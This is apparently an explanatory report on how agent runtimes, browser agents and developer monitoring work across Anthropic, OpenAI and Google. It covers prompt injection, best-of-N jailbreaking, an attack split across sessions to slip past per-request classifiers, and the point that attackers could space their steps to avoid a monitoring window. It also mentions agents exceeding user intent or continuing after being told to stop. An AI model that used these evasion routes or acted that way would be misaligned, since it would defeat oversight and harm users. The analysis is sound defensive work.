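Large companies often can't send their code and files to a model developer's sandbox. Under Anthropic's single-container design, they had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness themselves. Once the harness could call a sandbox as a tool, the sandbox could run anywhere. In May 2026 Anthropic added self-hosted sandboxes, which run on the builder's machines or with a provider such as Cloudflare or Modal while Anthropic runs the agent loop.

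Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that a self-hosted sandbox works through a queue. When the shop starts a session, Anthropic places it in the queue. A worker, a program on the shop's own machine, claims the session and downloads the agent's skills and stored memory. Each time Claude requests a command, the worker runs it locally and sends the result back to Anthropic. The worker needs only outbound web connections, so the shop doesn't have to open its network to incoming ones. If no worker is connected, new sessions wait in the queue. The shop can therefore stop its agents from running code by shutting down the worker.

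The builder regains control of the files, the machine and the network rules, and can apply its existing monitoring and firewalls. A partner's sandbox can offer much of the same control. Cloudflare, for example, lets builders restrict which domains an agent reaches, run their own code on each request, and open a command line in a sandbox while the agent is using it.

The builder also takes on more work. If it wants to use placeholders for its keys, it has to run the proxy that swaps them for the real ones. It must keep its main Claude API key off the worker's machine, where the agent's commands could read it. Sessions can no longer attach files or code repositories through Anthropic, so the builder has to supply these another way.

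Anthropic oversells the privacy of this arrangement. *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that files and repositories don't leave the builder's perimeter, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. If Claude opens a contract in the sandbox, the text it reads is sent to Anthropic. A file stays private only if the agent never opens it, or if a script processes it locally and returns just the answer. For example, the shop could keep customers' names on its own machine by having a script count late deliveries and report only the total.

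OpenAI's arrangement is similar. According to E2B, a sandbox provider, OpenAI's cloud runs the agent and keeps the session's state, while commands and file edits happen in E2B's sandbox. A builder using its own machine installs Codex's command-line program there and allows outbound connections to OpenAI. OpenAI also offers automatic review in this setup, with restricted network access and limits on where the agent can write files. Applications built with OpenAI's SDK have to add their own reviewer, so at least in this case the hosted service makes a safeguard easier to add, though the builder still has to enable it.

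### Reaching private tools through a tunnel

A sandbox on the builder's machine runs the agent's code, but the agent may also need tools on a private network, such as an internal customer database. Anthropic's loop runs outside that network and normally can't reach them. An MCP tunnel lets the loop reach the tools without putting them on the public internet. Builders can use tunnels with Anthropic's sandboxes or their own.

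Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes two programs that the builder runs inside its own network. One, made by Cloudflare, opens an outbound connection and carries Anthropic's requests back along it. The other is a proxy that decrypts each request, checks that its destination is in an allowed range, and passes it to the right MCP server. A second layer of encryption between Anthropic and this proxy keeps Cloudflare from reading the requests, although Cloudflare still learns when traffic flows and how much.

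The tunnel doesn't prove to the database that a request is legitimate, so the builder has to set up a login for each MCP server. The builder also has to protect the tunnel's keys and renew its certificates. An attacker who obtained both the tunnel token and one of the private encryption keys could impersonate the proxy and read requests. Anthropic offers the tunnels as a research preview and doesn't commit to keeping them running, so they are poorly suited to a service that has to stay available. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* also relies on outbound connections. A program inside the builder's network fetches requests from OpenAI, forwards them to the private server and returns the responses.

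### Running the whole service

When Anthropic introduced self-hosted sandboxes, The Decoder noted in *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* that a company still couldn't run the complete agent on its own premises. Six months later, on 12 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* that customers could run everything except the model themselves. This version is in private beta, and customers have to ask Anthropic's sales staff for access.

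Builders can therefore choose how much Anthropic hosts. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), from a German AI news site, describes three options: Anthropic hosts everything, the customer hosts the sandboxes, or the customer hosts the sandboxes, the service and its session history. In the fully self-hosted version, the customer runs the server that contains the harness, a database for the session history, and the workers that execute commands. The customer can also keep credentials in its own secrets manager. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) points out that the customer also has to patch the server and get the firewall rules right.

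This divides control much as an SDK does. Anthropic writes the harness and the customer runs it. The programming interface is the same as the hosted service's, so the customer can move an agent in-house without rewriting it.

Claude itself still runs outside the customer's systems, so every prompt and tool result goes to Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whichever the customer has chosen to supply the model. In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) reviewed the documentation without testing the software and found two details that the announcement omits. First, if the customer gets Claude directly from Anthropic, each model call includes identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and the customer can't turn them off. These identifiers contain no names or content, but they let Anthropic attribute usage to a particular agent. Second, if one of Anthropic's safety classifiers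 declines a request, a different and possibly less capable Claude model may answer it. The customer learns of the switch only by reading the session's record, but can turn this fallback off and receive the refusal instead.

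## Ready-made agents that operate browsers and computers

The developer of a ready-made agent, such as ChatGPT Work or Claude in Chrome, has already chosen the model, the harness and most of the rules. The user types a task and grants access to some accounts. Many of these agents work through a browser because many websites and older business programs have no API and are designed for people using a mouse.

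### From screen to click

A computer-use agent runs the usual agent loop on a screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes. The harness performs these and sends back a new screenshot. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude tells the harness in a single reply to left-click 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 60 pixels from the top, type "pictures of cats", and take a new screenshot.

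The actions in such a batch depend on each other. If the click misses the search box, the text may end up in another field, so Anthropic tells builders to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step.

The model can also work from the structure of a page. The harness gives it the page's text and a list of controls, and the model returns an instruction to press the button labelled "Create badge" without having to find it in a picture. OpenAI supports both methods, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends a third, in which the model writes a script that operates the browser. A script is harder to supervise than a single request to press "Pay", because it can contain many actions and the person approving it has to read code. A sample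 program from OpenAI prints the script and waits for someone to type "yes".

### Booking a train ticket

ChatGPT Work is OpenAI's agent for longer tasks. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so a task can continue after the user has turned off their phone. Suppose someone asks it to book a seat on a Friday morning train. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains where it would stop and ask:

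1. **Opening the site.** By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it visits a new website.
2. **Signing in.** ChatGPT pauses at the login page. A second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser. The model operating the browser never sees it.
3. **Choosing the train.** ChatGPT reads the timetable, picks a train and fills in the passenger's details. It can normally do all this without asking.
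4. **Paying.** ChatGPT asks in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, even if the user has already allowed the site.

The last pause matters most because a wrong date costs no money until someone pays. The user can remove the first pause by letting ChatGPT judge web addresses itself, or by allowing every site, which OpenAI advises against. If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the browser. Some websites block automated browsers. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT's browser works best with simple login systems.

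OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, but the guide doesn't explain whether the model or the harness decides which actions are consequential. If the model decides, a hidden instruction that misleads it might also cause it to skip the confirmation.

It is unclear whether Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could finish the same booking. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take under any settings. But according to the product page, *Claude in Chrome*, purchases "wait for you", which suggests that Claude can make them once the user agrees. Until Anthropic clarifies this, users should assume that the extension can spend money.

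### The products on sale at the end of 2026

OpenAI has renamed and merged its browser agents several times. It folded an early one, Operator, into ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now refers readers to ChatGPT Work, which the company introduced on 9 July 2026. OpenAI closed its web browser, Atlas, on 9 August 2026, less than a year after launching it. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down and it has some homework left* (2026), the company moved Atlas's abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app, Codex and a Chrome extension. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the extension can now fill out forms and send messages in a user's open tabs.

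Anthropic describes a similar change in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. A task started in the browser now belongs to Claude Cowork, the company's agent for longer work, so the user can continue it on a phone or in the desktop app. Google builds its agent, called auto browse, into Chrome itself. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported its arrival on American Android phones in August, and Business Standard's *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India* covers its launch there.

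| Product | Browser it operates | Who can use it | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | A remote one with its own logins | Paid ChatGPT plans except Go | Before new sites, by default, and before consequential actions |
| ChatGPT extension | The user's own, with existing logins | All ChatGPT plans | Depends on the permissions in place |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own, with existing logins | Paid Claude plans | Before certain sensitive actions; before every action in manual mode |
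| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | The user's own Chrome | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in some countries | Before some sensitive actions |

The difference in the second column matters most for security. The cloud browser can reach only the accounts that the user has signed into within it, though those sessions last until they expire or the user clears them. An extension in the user's browser can start with access to email, work systems and whatever else the user is signed into, and a hostile web page that misleads the agent could try to use any of them. Anthropic recommends running Claude in a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This is good advice, but using a separate profile removes much of the convenience that makes people install an extension.

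### The same ability through the API

A builder who buys computer use through the API has to supply more. Anthropic's computer use tool doesn't yet work in Claude Managed Agents, so the builder must supply both a machine with a screen for Claude to operate and the software that carries out Claude's clicks. OpenAI lets builders run the browser themselves, rent one from a partner such as Browserbase, or use one that OpenAI hosts through its Agents API.

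The builder also decides which actions need confirmation, and can be much stricter than any finished product. In one of OpenAI's samples, the model has to find the collection code for a parcel. The builder's code allows only screenshots and a left click on one control, and blocks everything else. It checks the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved. OpenAI's booking demo waits for approval before submitting a reservation.

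Builders don't have to be this careful. Google comes closest to setting a common rule. Its Gemini API can attach a safety decision to an action the model proposes, marking it as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation, but the builder's application has to ask the user. Tech Dev Notes' *Computer use* (2026), an unofficial log of changes to Google's documentation, records that builders can disable some of the safety policies. Google warns them that their applications may still receive confirmation requests and must handle them.

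Getting approval at the right time is harder when Claude batches several actions in one reply. Claude could fill in a form and submit it in the same reply, so a builder who asks for approval once per reply may ask too late or show the user too little. Anthropic tells builders to check before each action runs.

A finished product can save people from having to work out how to handle passwords. In ChatGPT Work, users enter their passwords in a secure form that bypasses the model. Anthropic's API guide tells builders whose agent has to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, where the model can read them. It also warns that logging in makes a prompt injection more dangerous. A careful builder could design something like OpenAI's form, but every builder would have to do so separately.

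At least one of Anthropic's protections applies automatically. Classifiers scan what the computer use tool returns, including screenshots, for hidden instructions. When they find a likely one, they steer Claude to check whether it came from the user before acting on it. Builders have to contact Anthropic's support to turn this off, so even careless ones normally keep it.

### From watching to automatic checks

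Early products relied on the user to monitor the agent. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites. Fortune (2025) described a similar mode in Atlas, along with a logged-out mode in which the agent worked without the user's accounts. Newer products require less monitoring. OpenAI says an advantage of the cloud browser is that people can leave while it works, and its guide doesn't mention a watch mode.

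Claude in Chrome lets the user choose among three levels of supervision. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, now the default for the side panel, a separate check blocks any consequential action, such as submitting a form or sending a message, that doesn't match the user's original request. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking before every step. The third mode skips both the questions and the check. Anthropic's guide says that permanent deletions need the user's permission in every mode, which is hard to reconcile with a mode that never asks.

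Automatic mode could well be safer than manual mode for ordinary users. Someone who has to approve forty clicks to book a train will probably stop reading the requests by the tenth, while an automatic check stays equally thorough throughout. But the check can catch only actions that depart from the user's request. If a user asks for a convenient train and hidden text on the page steers Claude towards an expensive one, the purchase still appears to match the request. Vague instructions make such departures even harder to detect. OpenAI's old guide to ChatGPT agent told users to avoid prompts like "Check my email and handle everything", and the same advice makes sense here.

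Developers also keep their agents away from some sites. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude can't visit adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and that it asks before opening financial sites. Anthropic admits that its list is probably incomplete. Company administrators can instead allow only the sites that employees need, which is much stronger protection because a new malicious page won't be on the approved list.

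### How often prompt injection succeeds

Prompt injection is the main risk for all of these products, because a misled agent can act with the user's authority. To protect Claude in Chrome against it, Anthropic trains Claude to recognize and refuse malicious instructions, screens incoming content with one classifier, and uses another to check actions before they run.

According to Anthropic's safety guide, fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with the company's current protections, in an internal test that combined techniques already known to work. That is an impressive result if it holds outside the test.

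The guide doesn't say how many attacks Anthropic tried, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. It also doesn't give the rate with the protections turned off, which would show how much protection the classifiers add beyond Claude's training. The biggest uncertainty is how well the protections would handle new attacks, because Anthropic tested known techniques and warns that new ones may fall outside its evaluations. A determined attacker would study the classifiers and keep adjusting the hidden text until something worked. The figure is also for a particular model, and Anthropic's API examples already use a later one, Claude Opus 5.5.

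Even a very low success rate can matter at scale. If agents made a million visits to pages where attackers had hidden instructions, a success rate of 0.08% would mean 800 successful attacks. The risk to one person booking a train is small, but a developer with millions of users should expect some of them to lose data or money.

The other developers have disclosed less. OpenAI called prompt injection one of the most significant risks it was defending against in Atlas. In its guide to the cloud browser, it says it tests for such attacks and that some risk remains, but doesn't say how often they succeed. Google says it trains its models to detect known threats. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had not backed its claims about this training with published research or results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system.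 Google's earlier *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* relied on ethics and safety evaluations of the underlying general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google also did some red-teaming. Across the industry, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of 30 products.

Some evidence has come from outside the companies. In October 2025, soon after Atlas launched, Fortune reported that several people had posted successful injections against it on social media, including one that worked through the clipboard. These show that the attacks were possible, but nobody counted the failed attempts, so there is no success rate to compare with Anthropic's. A fair comparison would need outsiders to run the same attacks on each product, with protections on and off, and to let the attackers adapt.

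### Telling websites that an agent is visiting

The protections so far defend the user, but websites also need to tell whether a visitor is a person, a legitimate agent or a hostile program pretending to be one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes a solution in which the cloud browser digitally signs each request, using a standard method for web messages, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Several companies that protect websites, including Cloudflare and Akamai, check the signatures automatically. The site's owner can then allow or block ChatGPT.

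A signature is far better evidence of who sent a request than a name in the request, which any program can copy. But it proves only that the request came from ChatGPT, and requests from an agent misled by a prompt injection still carry valid signatures.

OpenAI's instructions cover the cloud browser, which the company runs. They don't mention the extension, which works inside the user's own browser with the user's logins, so a website might have trouble telling the extension's requests from the user's. A builder who runs a browser through the API has the same problem, because OpenAI doesn't send the requests. Signing therefore works most naturally when the model developer also runs the browser.

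### Has the user become the builder?

With a hosted runtime, the builder writes the instructions and decides which accounts the agent can use. With a ready-made agent, the user does both, often by typing one sentence and clicking a few times. The user takes on this part of the builder's role without needing to know how the agent works.

Anthropic's safety guide states that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including purchases, messages and compliance with each website's terms. But users have far less control than builders. A builder can limit an agent to one button, as in OpenAI's parcel example, or write a check that rejects any payment above £50. A user of Claude in Chrome can approve or refuse sites and choose one of three modes, but can't inspect or replace the automatic check. Under Anthropic's terms, the user is still responsible if that check fails.

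Most users would probably do worse with more control. OpenAI's cloud browser by default provides a password form that the model can't read and checks login pages for phishing, and very few people would think to set up either themselves. This is the strongest argument that recentralization brings agents under safeguards, but users can loosen many of the settings when the questions become annoying. Company administrators can restrict Claude to approved sites regardless of what employees prefer. Someone using the extension at home, with their email and bank open in other tabs, has nobody to do this for them.

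## What the developer can see and stop in each arrangement

If neither the user nor the builder notices that an agent has gone wrong, the model developer may be the only other party able to stop it. Some of the developer's safeguards apply wherever people use its model, while others require the agent to run on its servers. In 2023, OpenAI could already ban AutoGPT's users, even though it ran only the model behind their agents. The safety case for recentralization therefore depends on how much safety the developer adds by running the rest of the agent.

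### Safeguards that come with the model

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and that training affects every call, whoever wrote the harness. Trained refusals sometimes fail, so developers also run classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs.

Classifiers still run when a customer has negotiated zero data retention, and Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its usage policy. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, whatever the customer's arrangement. OpenAI makes a narrower exception for images, keeping an image for manual review if its scan detects possible child sexual abuse material. Zero data retention therefore covers only traffic that isn't flagged and that no law requires the developer to keep.

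When a developer finds abuse, it can refuse further calls from the account. This stops any agent that depends on those calls, even if the developer doesn't know where the agent runs. But it can also stop legitimate agents, such as those of a shop whose API key was stolen. A ban does little against someone who can switch to another company's model.

A developer can restrict access to a model without having to detect anything. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company classes a model as a Covered Model when its abilities, for example in cybersecurity or scientific reasoning, are a large step up from earlier models and would make misuse more dangerous. The first two, on 9 June 2026, were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, they share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity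 and biology. Anthropic made Fable generally available and offered Mythos only to approved partners. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic has since kept a similar limit on Mythos 5.1.

So Anthropic restricts access to the version of the model without the extra safeguards. A builder without approval can't get Mythos by writing a different harness or buying Claude through Amazon because, Anthropic says, "these policies follow the model". The remaining risk is that an approved partner misuses its access or loses a key.

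Usage rules also apply in every arrangement. They don't prevent violations by themselves, but the developer can ban those who break them. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for their own users' compliance, which is reasonable because it keeps so little record of what those users do.

### Safeguards that need the developer's servers

The developer receives the full session record from a hosted runtime, but only what the builder's harness sends through the plain API.

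If the sandbox is also on the developer's servers, the developer can limit which websites the agent's code contacts. It can also shut down the sandbox while a script is running, whereas an API provider can only refuse the next model call. If the developer keeps the agent's credentials in a vault, it can stop supplying them, though this doesn't revoke them. If it removes a Slack token from the vault, the agent can no longer use the token, but a thief with a copy can until Slack or the shop cancels it.

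The documentation for these services describes such controls mainly as tools for the builder. The developer could presumably use them too, but that is an inference from where the software runs. The table includes such inferences, and its column for the builder's own harness also covers agent SDKs.

| Safeguard | Builder's own harness or an SDK | Hosted loop, self-hosted sandbox | Fully hosted | Ready-made agent |
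|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers on model calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; some products also check actions |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usage rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full session record | Builder has it; OpenAI's SDK also sends a trace by default | Developer has it until the builder deletes it | Developer has it, along with the sandbox's files | Depends on the product and where it runs |
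| Network limits | Builder | Builder | Builder chooses; developer enforces | Developer blocks some sites; users and administrators can add limits |
| Cutting off credentials | Builder | Builder; developer could withhold those in its vault | Builder; developer could withhold those in its vault | User |
| Stopping a run | Developer can refuse model calls | Developer can end the loop, but not a command already running | Developer can end the loop and shut down the sandbox | In the cloud, as for full hosting; elsewhere, by refusing model calls |
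| Zero data retention | For approved customers, with eligible models and features | No | No | Claude Code only, for some business customers, among Anthropic's products |

The last column leaves out a lot of variation. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and go through a separate check before acting. A program on the user's own laptop can also leave a long record with the developer. For business customers, Anthropic stores transcripts of local Claude Code and Cowork sessions for six years as part of its Compliance API, unless the customer has set its own retention period or has zero retention for those sessions.

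### One attack under three arrangements

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some misuse shows only across many requests. As an illustration, a thief has stolen the shop's Claude API key and wants the customer records of another firm. The thief's agent asks Claude to do six jobs:

1. List the firm's staff from its public website.
2. Work out the usual pattern of its email addresses.
3. Write a script that reports which web addresses on a list respond.
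4. Explain an error message from a login page.
5. Fix a program that signs in to a website with saved accounts.
6. Sort a folder of files by whether they contain home addresses.

A salesperson or a website tester could have a good reason to make any one of these requests, but made in this order about the same firm, they look like steps in a break-in.

**Through the plain API**, Anthropic may be able to see the sequence. A typical harness sends the whole conversation with every call, so by the sixth job even a classifier that examines one request at a time could have the other five in its input. But the thief controls the harness and can start a new conversation for each job, keeping the results on a computer at home. Anthropic then receives six short requests with no visible connection. If the shop has zero retention, Anthropic discards each request after answering it and keeps only six classifier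 results, probably all clean. If Anthropic keeps the content, it can compare the requests later. Either way, it doesn't learn whether the scripts worked unless the thief's program sends back the results. It can close the account, but a script already on the thief's computer will keep running.

**With a self-hosted sandbox**, Anthropic runs the loop and writes the log. The thief can no longer choose which parts of a session Anthropic receives, because Anthropic's harness sends every command and receives every result. If the thief split the work across six sessions, no single session would show all of it, but all six would still be on Anthropic's servers under one account until someone deleted them. Anthropic still can't see the sandbox's network traffic, or any file that the commands process without returning its contents. It can end the session so that no more commands reach the thief's machine.

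**In full hosting**, the scripts, their output and the stolen files are in Anthropic's sandbox, and the login attempts come from Anthropic's network. Anthropic could stop the attack while a script is still running and would have most of the evidence afterwards.

A competent thief would therefore avoid full hosting. The extra visibility is more useful when an honest builder's agent does something it shouldn't, for example if the shop's delivery agent can't open a database and starts trying passwords. The shop chose hosting for convenience and isn't trying to hide anything, so the log will probably contain the whole sequence.

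The split-up attack is plausible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against about 50 organizations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

### Why hosted sessions fall outside zero retention

A hosted session can't work under zero data retention, because the harness needs the log to recover from a crash, and a customer who returns the next day expects the agent to remember the task. Anthropic therefore doesn't offer zero data retention for Claude Managed Agents.

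OpenAI excludes its Agents API, apparently for the same reason. OpenAI keeps an agent's state until the customer deletes it and holds separate abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts and responses, so deleting a session may not immediately remove everything OpenAI has about it.

A company with a zero-retention arrangement can step outside it by accident. If its programmers call Managed Agents, Anthropic accepts the request and treats it as a choice to leave the arrangement for that data. It does the same for its hosted code execution, which keeps data for up to 30 days. Anthropic is stricter with customers that use its setup for American health records, and its API rejects their requests for most ineligible features. A similar error message for zero-retention customers would prevent some of these accidents.

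The one exception in Anthropic's current text is "self-hosted Claude Managed Agents", which can have zero retention because the customer stores the transcripts. That reason applies to the fully self-hosted version released in November 2026, but not to a self-hosted sandbox, where Anthropic still keeps the history. The September edition of Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed self-hosted sandboxes among the excluded features. The current edition no longer names them, but a builder who self-hosts only the sandbox should assume that the session is still excluded from zero retention.

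When the developer hosts the agent, it therefore keeps a record that many security-conscious customers had arranged for it not to keep. Those customers can still use an SDK or their own harness with zero retention, if the developer offers that for the model they want. Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models in June 2026.

### The dispute over 30 days

From 9 June, anyone using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 had to accept 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs, on every platform that sold the models. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the data stayed with the cloud provider. An organization with zero retention could keep that setting for most of its work and turn on retention in a single workspace for the new models.

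Anthropic said the rule changed nothing for customers without a zero-retention arrangement. Its documents are a little confusing about how it handled those customers' data before. Anthropic states that it doesn't retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models, but on the same page it describes 30 days as "standard" retention. Most likely, it was already keeping ordinary customers' prompts for about a month. OpenAI states more clearly that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days unless a customer has approval to exclude its content.

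Anthropic justified the rule with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single variation may look like an odd question, and the attack becomes obvious only when the prompts have been stored and can be viewed together. Anthropic made the same argument about espionage and data extortion campaigns. It also promised that its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access would be recorded in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter.

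Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

Customers objected, particularly in regulated industries. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they generally accepted the security argument, but adding a company that stores sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review anything the system flagged. Willing adds that the policy led Microsoft to restrict its employees' use of the models.

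On 19 August, as Anthropic had feared, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would look for patterns across requests while preserving zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, less than three months after the rule took effect. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

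That interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with the June argument. In its September announcement, Anthropic still said that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Yet for nearly three months it let some customers use Fable without that storage. Classifiers still checked individual requests, and Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies were unlikely to attack anyone. But it had also warned about thieves using enterprise customers' credentials, and a large company's key would be especially attractive to them. Anthropic evidently decided that it could tolerate the risk for a while, or that it had to keep the customers.

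Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave reasons for storing data but not for storing it for 30 days in particular.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November 2026. Published accounts describe roughly this process:

1. Claude answers a request, and the prompt and response go to storage that the customer controls, at Amazon or Google. Anthropic and its cloud partners then delete their temporary copies.
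2. Monitoring software examines the stored data for patterns across requests. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans.
3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the contents as harm categories, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The case itself includes no prompts or responses.
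4. The customer's security team reads the transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also receives an alert, but it can't open the conversations that triggered it. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, as Help Net Security explains. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

Customers on the new system must still keep Fable and Mythos data for 30 days, but they keep it themselves, so headlines about Anthropic dropping its retention requirement are only partly right. The 25 November copy of Anthropic's documentation still lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as requiring 30 days' retention and rules out zero retention for them without Anthropic's express authorization.

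For the stolen key, this arrangement could work better than storage at Anthropic. An Anthropic reviewer who saw the six jobs might wonder whether the shop had hired a security tester, but the shop's staff would know it hadn't. They could cancel the key within minutes and leave the shop's other agents running.

It works less well if the customer is misusing Claude, because the people who review the evidence work for that customer. Anthropic would have its own alert, but no transcript to check it against. Its announcement doesn't explain what it will do if a customer ignores a Safety Case or reports that nothing is wrong. Even an honest customer has to find people to answer the alerts. A large bank has a security department for this, but the shop may not.

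If an attacker used access keys stolen from five companies, each company would hold about a fifth of the evidence, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic originally argued that it had to correlate activity across accounts, and the announcement doesn't say whether the new system can do this across different customers' accounts. If it can't, Anthropic can compare only the alerts, and each company's share of the activity may not trigger one.

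The company developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. Help Net Security rightly notes that this feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. They could judge whether the system protects their data, but that doesn't show whether it catches attacks. Anthropic's announcement includes testimonials but no detection rates.

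### How Private Safety Processing differs

OpenAI's design is similar, but the developer's role in enforcement is more explicit. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers get full alerts, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees with the decision can appeal and may choose to share the relevant conversations.

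A culprit therefore can't end the matter by ignoring an alert, but OpenAI may have to act on very little information. A label such as "offensive cyber activity, high severity" could apply to a criminal or to a bank testing its own defences, and OpenAI can't tell them apart unless the customer shows it the content.

By late November, OpenAI had added the system to its data documentation, which describes three arrangements for customers who would otherwise have ordinary zero retention:

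| Arrangement | Where the content is | Human review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | No, except for suspected child abuse images |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it, with the same exception for images |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Yes, for flagged content |

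OpenAI can, with written notice, stop offering particular models to particular customers under ordinary zero retention and use one of the last two arrangements instead. It limits Safety Retention to cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore treat a customer it suspects differently from other customers, whereas Anthropic's June rule covered everyone who wanted a given model. OpenAI's approach is easier on honest customers, but it helps only if OpenAI already has some reason for suspicion.

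None of the three arrangements covers the Agents API, so a builder who wants OpenAI to run the agent has to accept OpenAI's ordinary logs and stored sessions.

OpenAI may later see even less. Metz reports that the company is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from it even while its model is processing them. Any classifier would presumably have to run inside the same sealed system as the model and send out only its classification.

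### Having a record and reading it

Both companies describe the behaviour they look for. Anthropic looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Help Net Security adds agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI mentions people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or disguise a threat as routine research, and an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

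Anthropic also studies its traffic in bulk. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* reports that the company combines summaries of many interactions to find large-scale abuse, such as influence operations, and follows hacker forums for signs of new attacks. The combined summaries could reveal a campaign that no single conversation would, though they may be too coarse to catch one shop's misbehaving agent.

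The companies disclose much less about how closely they watch. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long a period its monitoring covers at once. Keeping this secret is reasonable, because an attacker who knew that the window was a week could wait eight days between steps. But that reason doesn't apply to basic results. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview reports how often the monitoring raises an alarm, how many alarms are false, or how long a dangerous agent usually runs before someone stops it.

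The retention documents for hosted sessions don't explain how much of a session is reviewed, which is what matters most to a builder. Anthropic says how long it keeps a Managed Agents transcript, but not whether any system reads the whole session. For Covered Models, it says that automated systems assess the retained data. OpenAI says it needs its abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its policies, but not how much of them any person or classifier examines.

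A classifier that checks each model call separately could miss the six-job attack even if every step were in one hosted log. The log would help an investigator afterwards, but the thief would already have the customer records. Unless a developer says it monitors whole sessions, a builder should treat the hosted log as evidence for later and set up its own alerts for anything it needs to stop in time.

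## How well developer oversight has worked

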